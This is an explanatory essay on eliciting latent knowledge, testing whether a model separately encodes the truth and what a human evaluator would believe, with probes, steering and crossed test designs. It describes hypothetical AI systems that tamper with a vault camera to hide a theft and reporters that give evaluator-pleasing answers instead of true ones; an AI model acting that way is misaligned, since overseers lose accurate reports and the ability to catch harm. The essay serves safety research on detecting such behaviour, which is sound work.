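# Testing whether a model separately represents what is true and what a human evaluator would believe

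## The problem: a reporter can learn human judgment instead of the truth

Eliciting latent knowledge is the AI safety problem of getting a trained model to report what it has worked out about a situation, when that may be more than the people using it can check. The obvious method is to train the model on questions with known answers. But people supply those answers based on what they can see and understand, so the model may learn to give either the true answer or the answer people would believe. The two answers are the same whenever people judge correctly.

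In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center, which researches the theory of AI alignment, gave the problem its name and standard example in a long report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report mostly uses one imaginary case, a diamond in a guarded building, and later papers still use its vocabulary.

### The diamond and the camera

The building, called the SmartVault, has a camera and many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the room through the camera but cannot work out how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system's central part is a *predictor*, a network that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for actions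 whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

Some of the action sequences this search finds are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond on its pedestal after a thief has taken it. The predicted footage looks fine, so people rate it highly. But the predictor could hardly have got the footage right without tracking the tampering somewhere in its computation, because the footage no longer depends on what is in the room. This information about the tampering is latent knowledge, meaning that the model has used it but no person has seen it. More cameras and more attentive raters would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

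They propose to ask the model instead. They add a second output, the *reporter*, to the predictor. The reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and shares the part of the predictor's network that works out what is going on. People label the reporter's training examples, so the training set contains only easy scenarios, in which a weak AI operates the actuators, any tampering is clumsy enough for a viewer to notice, and the labellers are confident of every label. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly on easy scenarios will also answer correctly on hard ones.

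### Two reporters with the same training loss

To find out how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, that can be used to compute the probability of the unobserved variables from the observed ones. The two nets have different variables. The human's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have one variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

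A *direct reporter* ("direct translator" in the 2021 report) starts from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond, checks which of the human's categories the diamond's location belongs to, and answers accordingly. A *human simulator* does not use most of those variables. It runs the human's own inference on only the footage and the actions, and gives the conclusion a human viewer would reach.

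Here *z* is the predictor's internal state, *o(z)* is the footage and actions in *z*, and *H(o)* is the verdict of a person who sees *o*. The human simulator computes *H(o(z))*. The direct reporter computes *T(z)*, where *T* translates the predictor's variables into human terms. The argument that the two reporters tie has four steps.

1. A person who watched the footage wrote each label, so each label is *H(o)*.
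2. The human simulator outputs *H(o(z))*, which matches every label, and its loss is zero.
3. The scenarios are easy, so *H(o)* is also the truth. The predictor tracks easy scenarios correctly, so *T(z)* is the truth as well, and the direct reporter's loss is zero too.
4. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, therefore gets nothing from the labels that favours either reporter.

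The reporters give different answers on *diverging cases*, inputs where the truth differs from the human verdict. The ideal training set contains only *agreeing cases*, where the two match. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's post on a contest for solutions, compares a safe diamond with a stolen one when a hacked camera hides the theft. The table also includes a theft that the camera shows, which is a kind of case the training set can contain.

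| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct reporter: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked | Diamond | No | Yes |

Real labels contain mistakes, which favour the human simulator over the direct reporter. If the training set includes a hacked-camera case, the viewer labels it "yes". The human simulator reproduces the error and incurs no loss, while the direct reporter incurs a loss for being right. Christiano and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix, partly because they think error rates can be greatly reduced. They estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct reporter, training can tolerate an error rate significantly below one in 10,000. They worry more about the tie between the two reporters,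 which remains even when every label is correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model.

Better labels can penalize a reporter that simulates the viewer, but they don't rule out one that simulates a more diligent viewer. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then writes the labels. If the camera software has a hundred flaws, the operator might exploit one while the viewer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is then correct where the viewer's would have been false, so a reporter that simulates the viewer does badly. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred flaws would fit the operator's labels as well as the direct reporter does. It would still fail on an attack that exploits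 some fact about transistors that no human knows.

So "human simulator" covers a family of reporters, and a claim that a model represents what the evaluator would believe has to specify the evaluator and what evidence it has. The evaluator need not be a person. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" to allow for any mechanism that scores answers. The evaluator also need not be missing any data. In one of their examples, a drone streams its laser scans directly to a human, who sees every point but can't interpret them.

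### From reporters to features

The vault example separates the predictor from the reporter for clarity. In an ordinary language model, one network both works out the situation and writes the answer, and Christiano and colleagues noted that it may become unclear whether such models use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) frames the worry in terms of a model's internal features, which may track the truth while its outputs fit what the evaluator can observe. Experiments can test this version by checking whether the model encodes "this is true" and "the evaluator would believe this" separately or as one thing, and which of them feeds its report.

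A capable model probably encodes something about the evaluator, because predicting a world with people in it requires a decent model of how people think. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would reuse that model of people.

*Activations* are the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes an input. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of them, but imagine a layer with only two. The first is +1 when the diamond is in the vault and −1 when it is gone. The second is +1 when a viewer would believe the diamond is there and −1 when the viewer would not. A safe diamond produces the activations (1, 1), a theft visible on camera produces (−1, −1), and a theft hidden by a hacked camera produces (−1, 1).

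A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations. Researchers usually treat the activations as a point in a space and a feature as a direction in that space. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), how far the point lies along the direction reflects how salient the feature is in the input. In the two-number layer, truth is the direction (1, 0) and the viewer's belief is (0, 1). To measure a feature, we project the point onto its direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The hacked camera gives −1 for truth and +1 for belief. In real networks, a feature's direction usually involves many activations.

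Researchers use the word "feature" for several different things, including directions, the units of a separately trained dictionary network, and nodes in a circuit (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Failing to find a direction for the evaluator's belief therefore would not prove that the model lacks the information.

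A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations. The common kind is linear, which means that training picks one weight per activation and the score is the weighted sum. If we train a probe for "the diamond is there" on agreeing cases only, which in the toy layer are the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all separate them perfectly. On the hacked camera, these three probes score −1, +1 and 0. The tie between the two reporters returns because a probe trained on labels is itself a small reporter. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this problem for anyone who searches a network for its diamond neuron, since the search might find a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron instead. They suggest that its relationships to other neurons might distinguish it, at least where the encoding is that simple. If the concept is a complicated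 function of the network's internals, they expect that a reporter could easily make up the structure researchers are looking for.

A probe also cannot recover what the network does not encode. Without the first activation, the toy layer would represent a safe diamond and a hacked camera as the same point.

Researchers usually grade probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores three scenarios with the diamond present at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two with the diamond gone at 0.5 and 0.2. The probe orders five of the six pairs correctly, failing only on 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, as the belief probe (0, 1) would if we graded it on truth using only diverging cases.

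Probes often score highly. For *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained linear probes to distinguish honest from deceptive responses, using activations from Google's Gemma 3 models at the end of each response. On the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.999, far higher than a classifier given only the text. A score this high shows that the activations separate the two sets of responses, but not which differences between the sets the probe detects or whether the model uses them.

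*Steering* tests whether the network uses a direction in its activations. The experimenter adds or removes the direction, lets the network finish its computation, and observes how the output changes. In the hacked camera example, the activations are at (−1, 1), and suppose the network answers "yes, the diamond is there". Subtracting 2 from the second activation moves the point to (−1, −1). If the answer changes to "no", the network's report depended on the viewer's belief.

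### Truth, evaluator's belief, model's belief, output

The first activation in the toy layer tracks the truth perfectly, but real models make mistakes, and a direct reporter that repeats a model's mistake can look just like a human simulator. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake so good that the predictor misses the swap too. The diamond is gone, but the evaluator believes it is there, the model's internal state represents it as there, and a direct reporter answers "yes". In the hacked-camera case, the diamond is also gone, the evaluator also believes it is there, and a human simulator also answers "yes". The two cases differ only in what the model believes, which nobody can observe directly.

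Friedl and colleagues formally define an answer as *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the variable in question, and *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world, given what the model has observed. Their running example is an AI that uses a weather station's readings to answer questions. If the wind gauge jams at zero and nothing else in the readings reveals the fault, "no wind" can be honest but false. They also prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough model that is in a position to guess a variable correctly will be truthful exactly when it is honest. Outside those conditions, labels of what is true are a poor substitute for labels of what the model believes.

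*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives to a factual question when no one is pressing it to deceive, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. This works well for catching a model that changes its answer under pressure, but it would not catch a human simulator, which can give the evaluator's view consistently without any pressure.

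Christiano and colleagues look for belief in the model's computation. They give informal signs of knowledge but no formal definition. One sign is that some feature of the computation correlates robustly with the fact, and that this correlation is part of the reason the model achieves a low loss. The predictor's record of the hacked camera would qualify, because the predicted footage would be wrong without it. This would be true whatever the reporter answered about the diamond.

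## What would count as representing the two separately

The claim that a model represents truth and the evaluator's belief separately can mean several things, and the weakest version is much easier to find evidence for than the strongest. Researchers therefore need to specify which version they mean before they run a test. In the definitions below, "truth" refers only to questions the model can answer correctly, where its own belief matches the facts.

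### Four claims of rising strength

1. *Decodable.* One probe reads truth from the activations, and another reads the evaluator's belief.
2. *Independently decodable.* Each probe stays accurate when the other property varies freely.
3. *Independently changeable.* Changing the model's encoding of one property leaves its encoding of the other in place.
4. *Selectively used.* Changing the encoding of one property changes the model's ordinary answers, and changing the encoding of the other does not.

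A probe for truth and a probe for the evaluator's belief may both be detecting the same property. If the evaluator is right about 90 of every 100 test items, a probe that predicts the evaluator's belief perfectly is also 90% accurate on truth.

Independent decoding requires a *crossed design*, a test set containing all four combinations of true or false with believed or disbelieved. The truth probe must score true statements above false ones whether or not they are believed, so it must rank disbelieved truths above believed falsehoods. The belief probe must rank those two groups in the opposite order. A single quantity can't produce both rankings, but it can still have a high overall AUROC for both truth and belief. For example, a quantity that adds truth and belief equally might score 1 for believed truths, 0 for disbelieved truths and believed falsehoods, and −1 for disbelieved falsehoods.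 With equal numbers of each combination, its AUROC is 0.875 for both truth and belief. Researchers therefore have to compare the scores of disbelieved truths and believed falsehoods directly. Even if both probes rank these groups correctly, that doesn't show that the network uses the information they decode.

Steering is the usual way to test whether the two can change independently, but the result is easy to misread. In the two-number layer from the vault example, subtracting 2 from the first activation cannot alter the second, so an unchanged belief reading at that layer is not evidence of separate representations. The informative reading comes from later layers, after the network has processed the change. Even there, a changed belief reading does not rule out separate representations. A model might work out what a viewer believes by starting from the facts and removing whatever the viewer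 cannot see. Changing its record of the facts would then correctly change its record of the viewer's belief.

Selective use is closest to what people want to know about a reporter, but a bad probe can produce the same result. If the supposed belief direction is just noise, pushing the activations along it changes no answers, and the model appears to answer from truth alone. To rule this out, the experimenter should show that the same push changes the model's answers to questions about what the evaluator thinks. The result also covers only the evaluators and questions in the test. A model could, for example, report the facts about geography but repeat popular opinion about medicine.

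### Five hypotheses and what they predict

The hacked camera of the vault example produces a believed falsehood. Its mirror image, a safe diamond behind a camera that shows an empty pedestal, is a disbelieved truth. Five hypotheses about the model make these predictions when someone asks whether the diamond is there:

| Hypothesis | Stolen, camera shows diamond | Safe, camera shows empty pedestal | What probes can read |
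|---|---|---|---|
| Only an evaluator-belief feature | Yes | No | Belief |
| Only a truth feature | No | Yes | Truth |
| One blended "acceptable statement" feature | Same answer to both | Same answer to both | A mixture |
| Two features, truth drives answers | No | Yes | Both |
| Two features, belief drives answers | Yes | No | Both |

A model's answers alone don't show whether it encodes only the evaluator's belief or also encodes the truth without reporting it. This is the most important distinction for safety, because we can elicit the truth only from a model that encodes it. Probes can distinguish the two cases, but they can't show which encoded feature drives the answers. A full test needs answers, probes, and an intervention on the encoded features to see how the answers change.

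The blended feature rises both when a statement is true and when people believe it. If the model's threshold for outputting "yes" is strict, it outputs "no" in both cases where truth and belief differ, and the feature works like "true and believed". If the threshold is lenient, it outputs "yes" in both, and the feature works like "true or believed". A blended *probe* is much weaker evidence for this hypothesis than blended answers would be, because a probe trained on cases where truth and belief agree can mix the two even when the network represents them separately, as in the two-number layer.

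### Probes can read properties the model has no use for

Independent decoding would be better evidence if networks encoded only what they needed. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) tested whether a model that encodes two properties also encodes their XOR, the property that holds when exactly one of the two does. He expected that models would not encode XORs they had no use for, but found that they did.

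Directions for the two properties do not by themselves give a model a direction for their XOR. If the four combinations of the properties are the corners of a square, the XOR puts diagonally opposite corners in the same class, and no straight line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, or 75%, so a linear probe that scores higher must be using another direction in the activations.

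Marks took true and false statements, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then ran them through Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B. Linear probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. They could also detect the XORs of these features almost perfectly, including "begins with Alice or contains 'not', but not both", which has no obvious use. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the accuracy of the probe for that XOR no longer exceeded 75%, so the direction the probe found depends on something the model learned in training.

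It is unclear how general this is. In the comments under the post, one researcher who tried the same test on product reviews with a different model reported early results above 90% on the two properties but no more than 75% on their XOR. Another found that Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one point in its training. One proposed explanation doesn't require the model to have any use for the XOR. A network may compute "begins with Alice" slightly differently whenever "not" is present, and a probe can pick up the difference if it is consistent.

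If XORs like these are common, truth and the evaluator's belief are hard to test separately, because their XOR is itself a meaningful property, namely whether people are wrong about the statement. Any two of these three properties determine the third. Suppose a model represents which statements are true and which topics attract misconceptions. The XOR of those two is the evaluator's belief. If the network encodes that XOR as a by-product, a linear probe will read the evaluator's belief correctly in all four cells of a crossed design, even though the model never uses it.

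XORs can also spoil the training of a truth probe. If the evaluator can check every training statement, "exactly one of true and uncheckable" coincides with "true" throughout the training set, so the probe gives weight to both directions. On uncheckable statements, the XOR is the opposite of "true". If activations vary by ±1 along each direction, the probe's scores go from ±2 in training to 0, which is no better than guessing. If they vary by ±2 along the truth direction and ±1 along the XOR, and the probe weights the directions in proportion, its scores fall from ±5 to ±3 and every answer is still right. How well a probe generalises would then depend on how strongly the network encodes truth relative to by-products like this XOR. The data partly fit this. A truth probe that Marks trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but probes transferred less well from plain statements to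 negated ones.

### Some reading makes any set of answers true

Mathematical logic gives a more general reason for caution. Logicians treat a sentence as true or false only under an interpretation, which is a choice of what each word refers to. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has an interpretation that makes them all true.

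A reporter that translates a network's internal states into English relies on an interpretation of what the English words refer to. If training requires only that the labellers' answers come out true, "diamond" can refer to whatever internal pattern goes with a labeller's "yes", which might be the pattern for a diamond appearing on camera. The reporter's translation is then faithful under that interpretation, but it gives the same answers as a human simulator.

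A linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit any labelling of those examples, as long as their activation vectors are linearly independent. Marks's probes had 5,120 weights and were trained on about 2,400 statements, so they could have fitted random labels perfectly. Their accuracy is informative because it held on the roughly 600 statements left out of training, where a probe trained on random labels would have done no better than chance.

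Testing on held-out data eliminates the most arbitrary translations of the network's internal patterns. It does not eliminate a translation that confuses "true" with "people believe it", unless the held-out data include cases where the truth and people's beliefs differ. Requiring the translation to be simple also helps, because a sufficiently complicated one could run the human simulator's whole inference itself and attribute the result to the network. The strongest check is whether the network's later computation uses the pattern as the translation implies.

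### Objections to belief probes, and a standard for them

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found a simple case in which probes that looked like truth detectors were picking up something other than truth. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell that trains small neural networks as probes on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. Using the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they confirmed that a probe trained on some topics does well on a topic it has not seen. But when they tested the probes on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of six did worse than chance. Adding other negated statements to the training data helped surprisingly little.

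Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection would still apply if probes handled negation better. A researcher can train and grade a truth probe only on statements whose truth is settled, which excludes, for example, whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. On the statements that remain, many other properties coincide with truth. Their examples include "true and commonly believed", "true and socially acceptable to assert", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". More varied data can rule out some of these, but they doubt that it can rule out all of them without including statements nobody can label reliably.

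The objection is weaker when the evaluator knows less than the researcher. A researcher can separate truth from lay opinion by using questions that are settled but that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. However, the labels can never separate truth from the beliefs of whoever wrote them.

Probes trained without labels have a related problem. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that looks for a direction in the activations that separates statements from their negations. It requires the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to about 1, without both being close to one half. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probabilities of any property and its absence sum to 1, including the probabilities that a statement is commonly believed and that it isn't. Common belief also meets the requirement for a statement and its negation,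 wherever people who accept the statement reject its negation. In Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiments, probes trained this way met the requirement almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57% of the time.

They followed this with a positive proposal. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four criteria that a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

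- *Accuracy*: what we decode is mostly true on subjects the model should know about. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs respect logic and survive rephrasing. If the model believes that Paris is in France, the probe should show disbelief in "Paris is not in France".
- *Uniformity*: the same decoding method works across subjects, so that it can be trusted on a subject where nobody has the answers.
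- *Use*: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

They illustrate use with a hypothetical prompt about someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence that it uses the representation. They admit that use is hard to test in general. True beliefs help a model whether it is trying to inform or deceive, so an experimenter who doesn't know what the model is doing cannot predict how changing a belief should affect its output.

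The four criteria were designed to find beliefs, and a feature that represents the evaluator's beliefs could satisfy most of them. It would be accurate on settled questions, because people are mostly right about those. It would be about as coherent as people are, and uniform across any subject they have opinions about. If the model reports what evaluators would believe, the feature also counts as used. To show that there are two features, researchers need to apply the criteria twice, with different standards of accuracy. Where the facts and the evaluator's beliefs differ, the truth feature should match the facts, and the belief feature should match the evaluator's verdicts. The truth feature should also affect performance on tasks that depend on the facts, such as predicting what the owner will find when opening the vault. The belief feature should affect predictions of what the evaluator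 will say or do.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare their list with an earlier one by Jacqueline Harding, who asks whether a representation carries information about a property, whether it could misrepresent that property, and whether the model uses it. They regard the possibility of misrepresentation as redundant, since a model that can mark a claim true can also do so wrongly. Misrepresentation is still worth testing for here because, when the model is mistaken and the evaluator is not, a feature for the model's own belief should reflect the mistake, which should also affect the model's other answers.

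Uniformity may be the hardest criterion for current models to meet. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when they negated the statements. One explanation they considered is that models have no general truth feature and encode truth differently for different kinds of statement. If so, a search for two features might instead find several that each apply to only some kinds of statement.

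### Whether a separate truth feature should exist at all

All of this assumes that a model might have a truth feature, which some researchers doubt for models trained on human text. Burns himself guessed in 2022 that the language models of the time encoded roughly what a human would call true and nothing more. He expected much stronger models to encode their own view as well.

Burns's argument starts with questions that the model can answer and people cannot. If a prompt lists such questions with their correct answers and then adds a new one, a good enough predictor should continue with another correct answer. To do that, it has to detect that the earlier answers are correct, and it can't rely on human opinion for this because people have no opinion on these questions. Burns gave a 75 to 80% chance that strong models encode truth in a readable way, either by default or after an easy change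 to the prompt or the training. He also sketched a way to identify the model's own view by its confident answers to questions that leave people undecided.

On a more sceptical view, a *base model*, one trained only to predict text, contains only human simulators, where "human" can mean a single author, a team of editors or a character in a novel. The model learned from what such sources wrote, so the closest thing it has to truth is a weighted consensus of their opinions, which it adjusts to suit whoever is speaking. It could develop a view of its own only if further training gave it a consistent character, such as a helpful assistant.

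But human text also describes people being wrong. In a story, thieves might empty the vault overnight, and a guard who suspects nothing might open it in the morning to show a visitor the diamond. Both the guard and the visitor believe the diamond is there, but the next sentence is likely to describe an empty pedestal. A model that tracks the state of the vault separately from the characters' beliefs will predict that sentence better. Levinstein and Herrmann make the general point with an investor who cares only about profit but still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, a system trained only to predict words may track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. In their view, whether it does is largely an empirical question.

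A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that the model has a separate feature for truth. Novels about vampires also have stable facts, which a model needs in order to predict their text. It may store facts about the real world in much the same way, as one more body of information to apply when it is relevant. The vault story shows that a model should separate the facts of a situation from what a character believes, but not that it marks real facts differently from facts inside a story.

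Paul Christiano replied to Burns that the important question is how simply truth can be decoded, that is, whether "report the truth" is a simpler procedure to read off the network than "use what you know to give the answer that minimises the loss", which is how a human simulator works. A model that understands something people don't must represent it somehow, but the representation may be hard to connect to English sentences, so on his account the mere existence of a truth feature does little to answer this question. If truth lies along a single direction, honest reporting is much simpler than most ways of cheating, and ordinary training with labels and a penalty for complexity should find it too. Christiano thought the odds of this were better than even, at least until models are some way past human ability.

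In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show one way a simple truth direction can arise. They start from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They support this idea with a corpus of news articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as certainly not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. This is indirect evidence at best, since an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

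Their artificial text consists of pairs of facts, such as "The capital city of France: Paris" followed by "Churchill's nationality: British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices whether the first fact is correct knows how far to trust its memory on the second. With a large number of possible attributes, the saving in prediction loss approaches

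H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is one bit when half the pairs are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are, so the incentive is small but not zero in mostly accurate text.

The simplest network Ravfogel and colleagues analyse has one layer. It retrieves the attribute it memorised for the subject and combines it with the opposite of the attribute in the text. If the two attributes match, they largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector than a mismatch would. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what remains after a true statement and makes the next prediction more confident. The rescaling also makes true and false statements linearly separable. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without it, no linear probe could separate the two at the first attribute. In a fuller version trained on text that was 99% true, the network memorised the facts within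 about 1,000 batches of training data, but the truth direction emerged only after about 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues also checked Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model from Meta. In its middle and late layers, a linear probe was over 95% accurate at separating true from false statements about which languages people speak. Putting two false statements before a new statement, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5. This fits the idea that the model tracks how truthful the surrounding text is, although they do not claim that Llama uses the same mechanism as their toy network.

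The dispute between Burns and the sceptics depends largely on what "true" means in the artificial text. Ravfogel and colleagues define it as the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data. A network trained on text that mostly repeated a misconception would, by the same mechanism, represent the misconception as true. Ravfogel and colleagues also choose the false attributes at random, whereas people tend to make the same mistakes. No single falsehood is common in the artificial text, so the network has no popular false belief to represent separately from the truth.

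## Building test cases where the truth and the evaluator's belief differ

People are right about most questions that are easy to check, so a typical collection of true and false statements contains few cases where the truth and the evaluator's belief differ. Researchers have to find or create more.

### A worked example with 1,000 statements

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 statements twice, once for whether each is true and once for whether the evaluator believes it.

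| | Believed | Disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 |
| False | 50 | 450 |

Suppose a test set has 1,000 true-or-false statements, and the evaluator's belief matches the truth on 900 of them. A probe that reads only the evaluator's belief, and reads it perfectly, gets those 900 right and the other 100 wrong when graded on truth, so its accuracy is 90%. A probe that reads the truth but makes a mistake on a random 10% of statements is also 90% accurate. On the 100 statements where belief and truth differ, the belief probe scores 0% and the truth probe scores about 90%.

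The correlation between the two labels measures how badly the set confuses them. For a two-by-two table, it is the product of the agreeing cells minus the product of the diverging cells, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

r = (450 × 450 − 50 × 50) / √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 200,000 / 250,000 = 0.8.

With 250 statements in each cell, the two products are equal and the correlation is 0. The belief probe's accuracy on truth then falls to 50%, the same as guessing, while the truth probe's stays at about 90%. But if each kind of diverging case makes up 5% of the statements a researcher can collect, getting 250 of each takes about 5,000 candidates.

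The number of diverging cases also limits how precisely anyone can measure a probe. These are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard kind of error bar for percentages:

| Diverging cases | Probe that gets 0% right | Probe that gets 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–16% | 70–97% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 83–94% |
| 500 | 0–1% | 87–92% |

Twenty diverging cases are enough to tell a pure belief probe from a good truth probe, but too few to detect a probe that tracks a mixture of truth and belief. A probe that is right on 75% of diverging cases in the long run will get at least 18 out of 20 right about one time in eleven, but will almost never get at least 90 out of 100. Scoring disbelieved truths and believed falsehoods separately also halves the number of cases behind each score. With 50 cases of one type, a score of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of 79–96%.

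These intervals are valid only if the cases are independent. If the 100 diverging cases are 20 misconceptions with five wordings each, and the probe gets all five wordings right or wrong together, the intervals should be as wide as they would be for 20 cases.

### Where diverging cases come from

Researchers can look for mistakes that people already make or set up situations in which an evaluator would be wrong. Either way, they need both true statements that the evaluator would think are false and false statements that the evaluator would think are true.

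| Source | Believed falsehood | Disbelieved truth |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | Eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion | Camels store fat in their humps |
| Past eras | The luminiferous aether transmits light waves | The continents move |
| Code with visible tests | Wrong code that passes the tests | Correct code that fails a faulty test |
| Hidden evidence | Stolen diamond, camera shows it in place | Safe diamond, camera shows an empty pedestal |
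| Machine-checked mathematics | n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0 | 0.999… equals 1 |

The best-known collection of misconceptions is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they expected some people to answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tested these questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 that they expected to work similarly, without testing them on GPT-3.

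It is doubtful whether TruthfulQA separates truth from what people believe. Lin and colleagues looked for false statements that are likely in a model's training text, including some that hardly anyone believes. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. A probe that marks this answer false separates truth from likely text, but not necessarily from human belief. True negations such as "Beijing is not in Japan" have the same limitation. People seldom write such sentences, but everyone who knows where Beijing is believes this one.

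Whether truth and belief differ on a question also depends on the evaluator. Lin and colleagues asked one person to answer 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and judged 94% of the answers true. For that evaluator, truth and belief agree on nearly all the questions. The truth labels also need checking. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) checked every question and updated 238 entries because correct answers were missing or out of date.

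Psychological myths come with better evidence about human belief. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested models on 50 of them, including "We only use 10% of our brains". They cite a 2014 survey of 829 people by Adrian Furnham and David Hughes, which found that 43% of the myths were believed. They compared the models with 150 psychology students from a later study by Elizabeth Meinz and colleagues, for which they give two belief rates, 63% and 51%. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 22%, and GPT-4o 24%. These models' answers therefore differ from common opinion on many of the myths, which makes the myths promising test cases.

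However, all 50 myths count as false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. A researcher would have to add true statements that people disbelieve. Truth and the evaluators' belief differ only for myths that most evaluators accept, and an average belief rate doesn't show which myths those are. Some of the truth labels are also debatable, such as those for "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people" and "Intelligence tests are biased against certain groups".

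*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) draws on systems of mistaken belief from past eras. For historical figures such as Darwin, it covers all four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed. Because Darwin can't be surveyed, the belief labels are a language model's guesses at what he would have accepted. The set also needs a separate category for modern facts he could never have heard of, because not having considered a claim is different from rejecting it.

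Code is convenient because the researcher can use one set of tests to establish the truth and show the evaluator another. For example, a function meant to return the median of a list might sort the list and return the middle element, which is wrong for most lists of even length. If the evaluator's tests use only lists of odd length, the function passes, and an evaluator who looks only at the results believes that it works. To create the opposite case, where the evaluator disbelieves something true, the researcher gives a correct function a faulty test that expects 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The function returns 2.5 and fails the test, so the evaluator rejects it.

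These labels describe an evaluator who doesn't read the code. A programmer who does might spot the mistake in seconds. The hidden tests can also miss bugs, so some code labeled "correct" will be wrong. And a model that wrote a bug may not represent the code as wrong.

Hiding evidence from the evaluator gives the researcher the most control. The sentence "The diamond is on the pedestal" can appear in all four cells, so its wording, topic and plausibility cannot reveal which cell it belongs to, which is impossible to achieve with a list of misconceptions. Friedl and colleagues offer a way to plan such cases, using diagrams that show how variables affect each other and which ones the evaluator can observe. Measurement-tampering datasets, which researchers use to train reporters, rely on the same idea.

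Test cases that hide evidence from the evaluator have their own shortcut, because the prompt has to tell the model what the evaluator cannot see. If every diverging case mentions a hacked camera, a probe can succeed by detecting the word "hacked". The researcher can prevent this by including cases where the camera is hacked but the diamond it shows is really there. As with the story about the vault guard, a model could also keep track of the situation in the prompt without distinguishing facts from popular opinions it learned in training.

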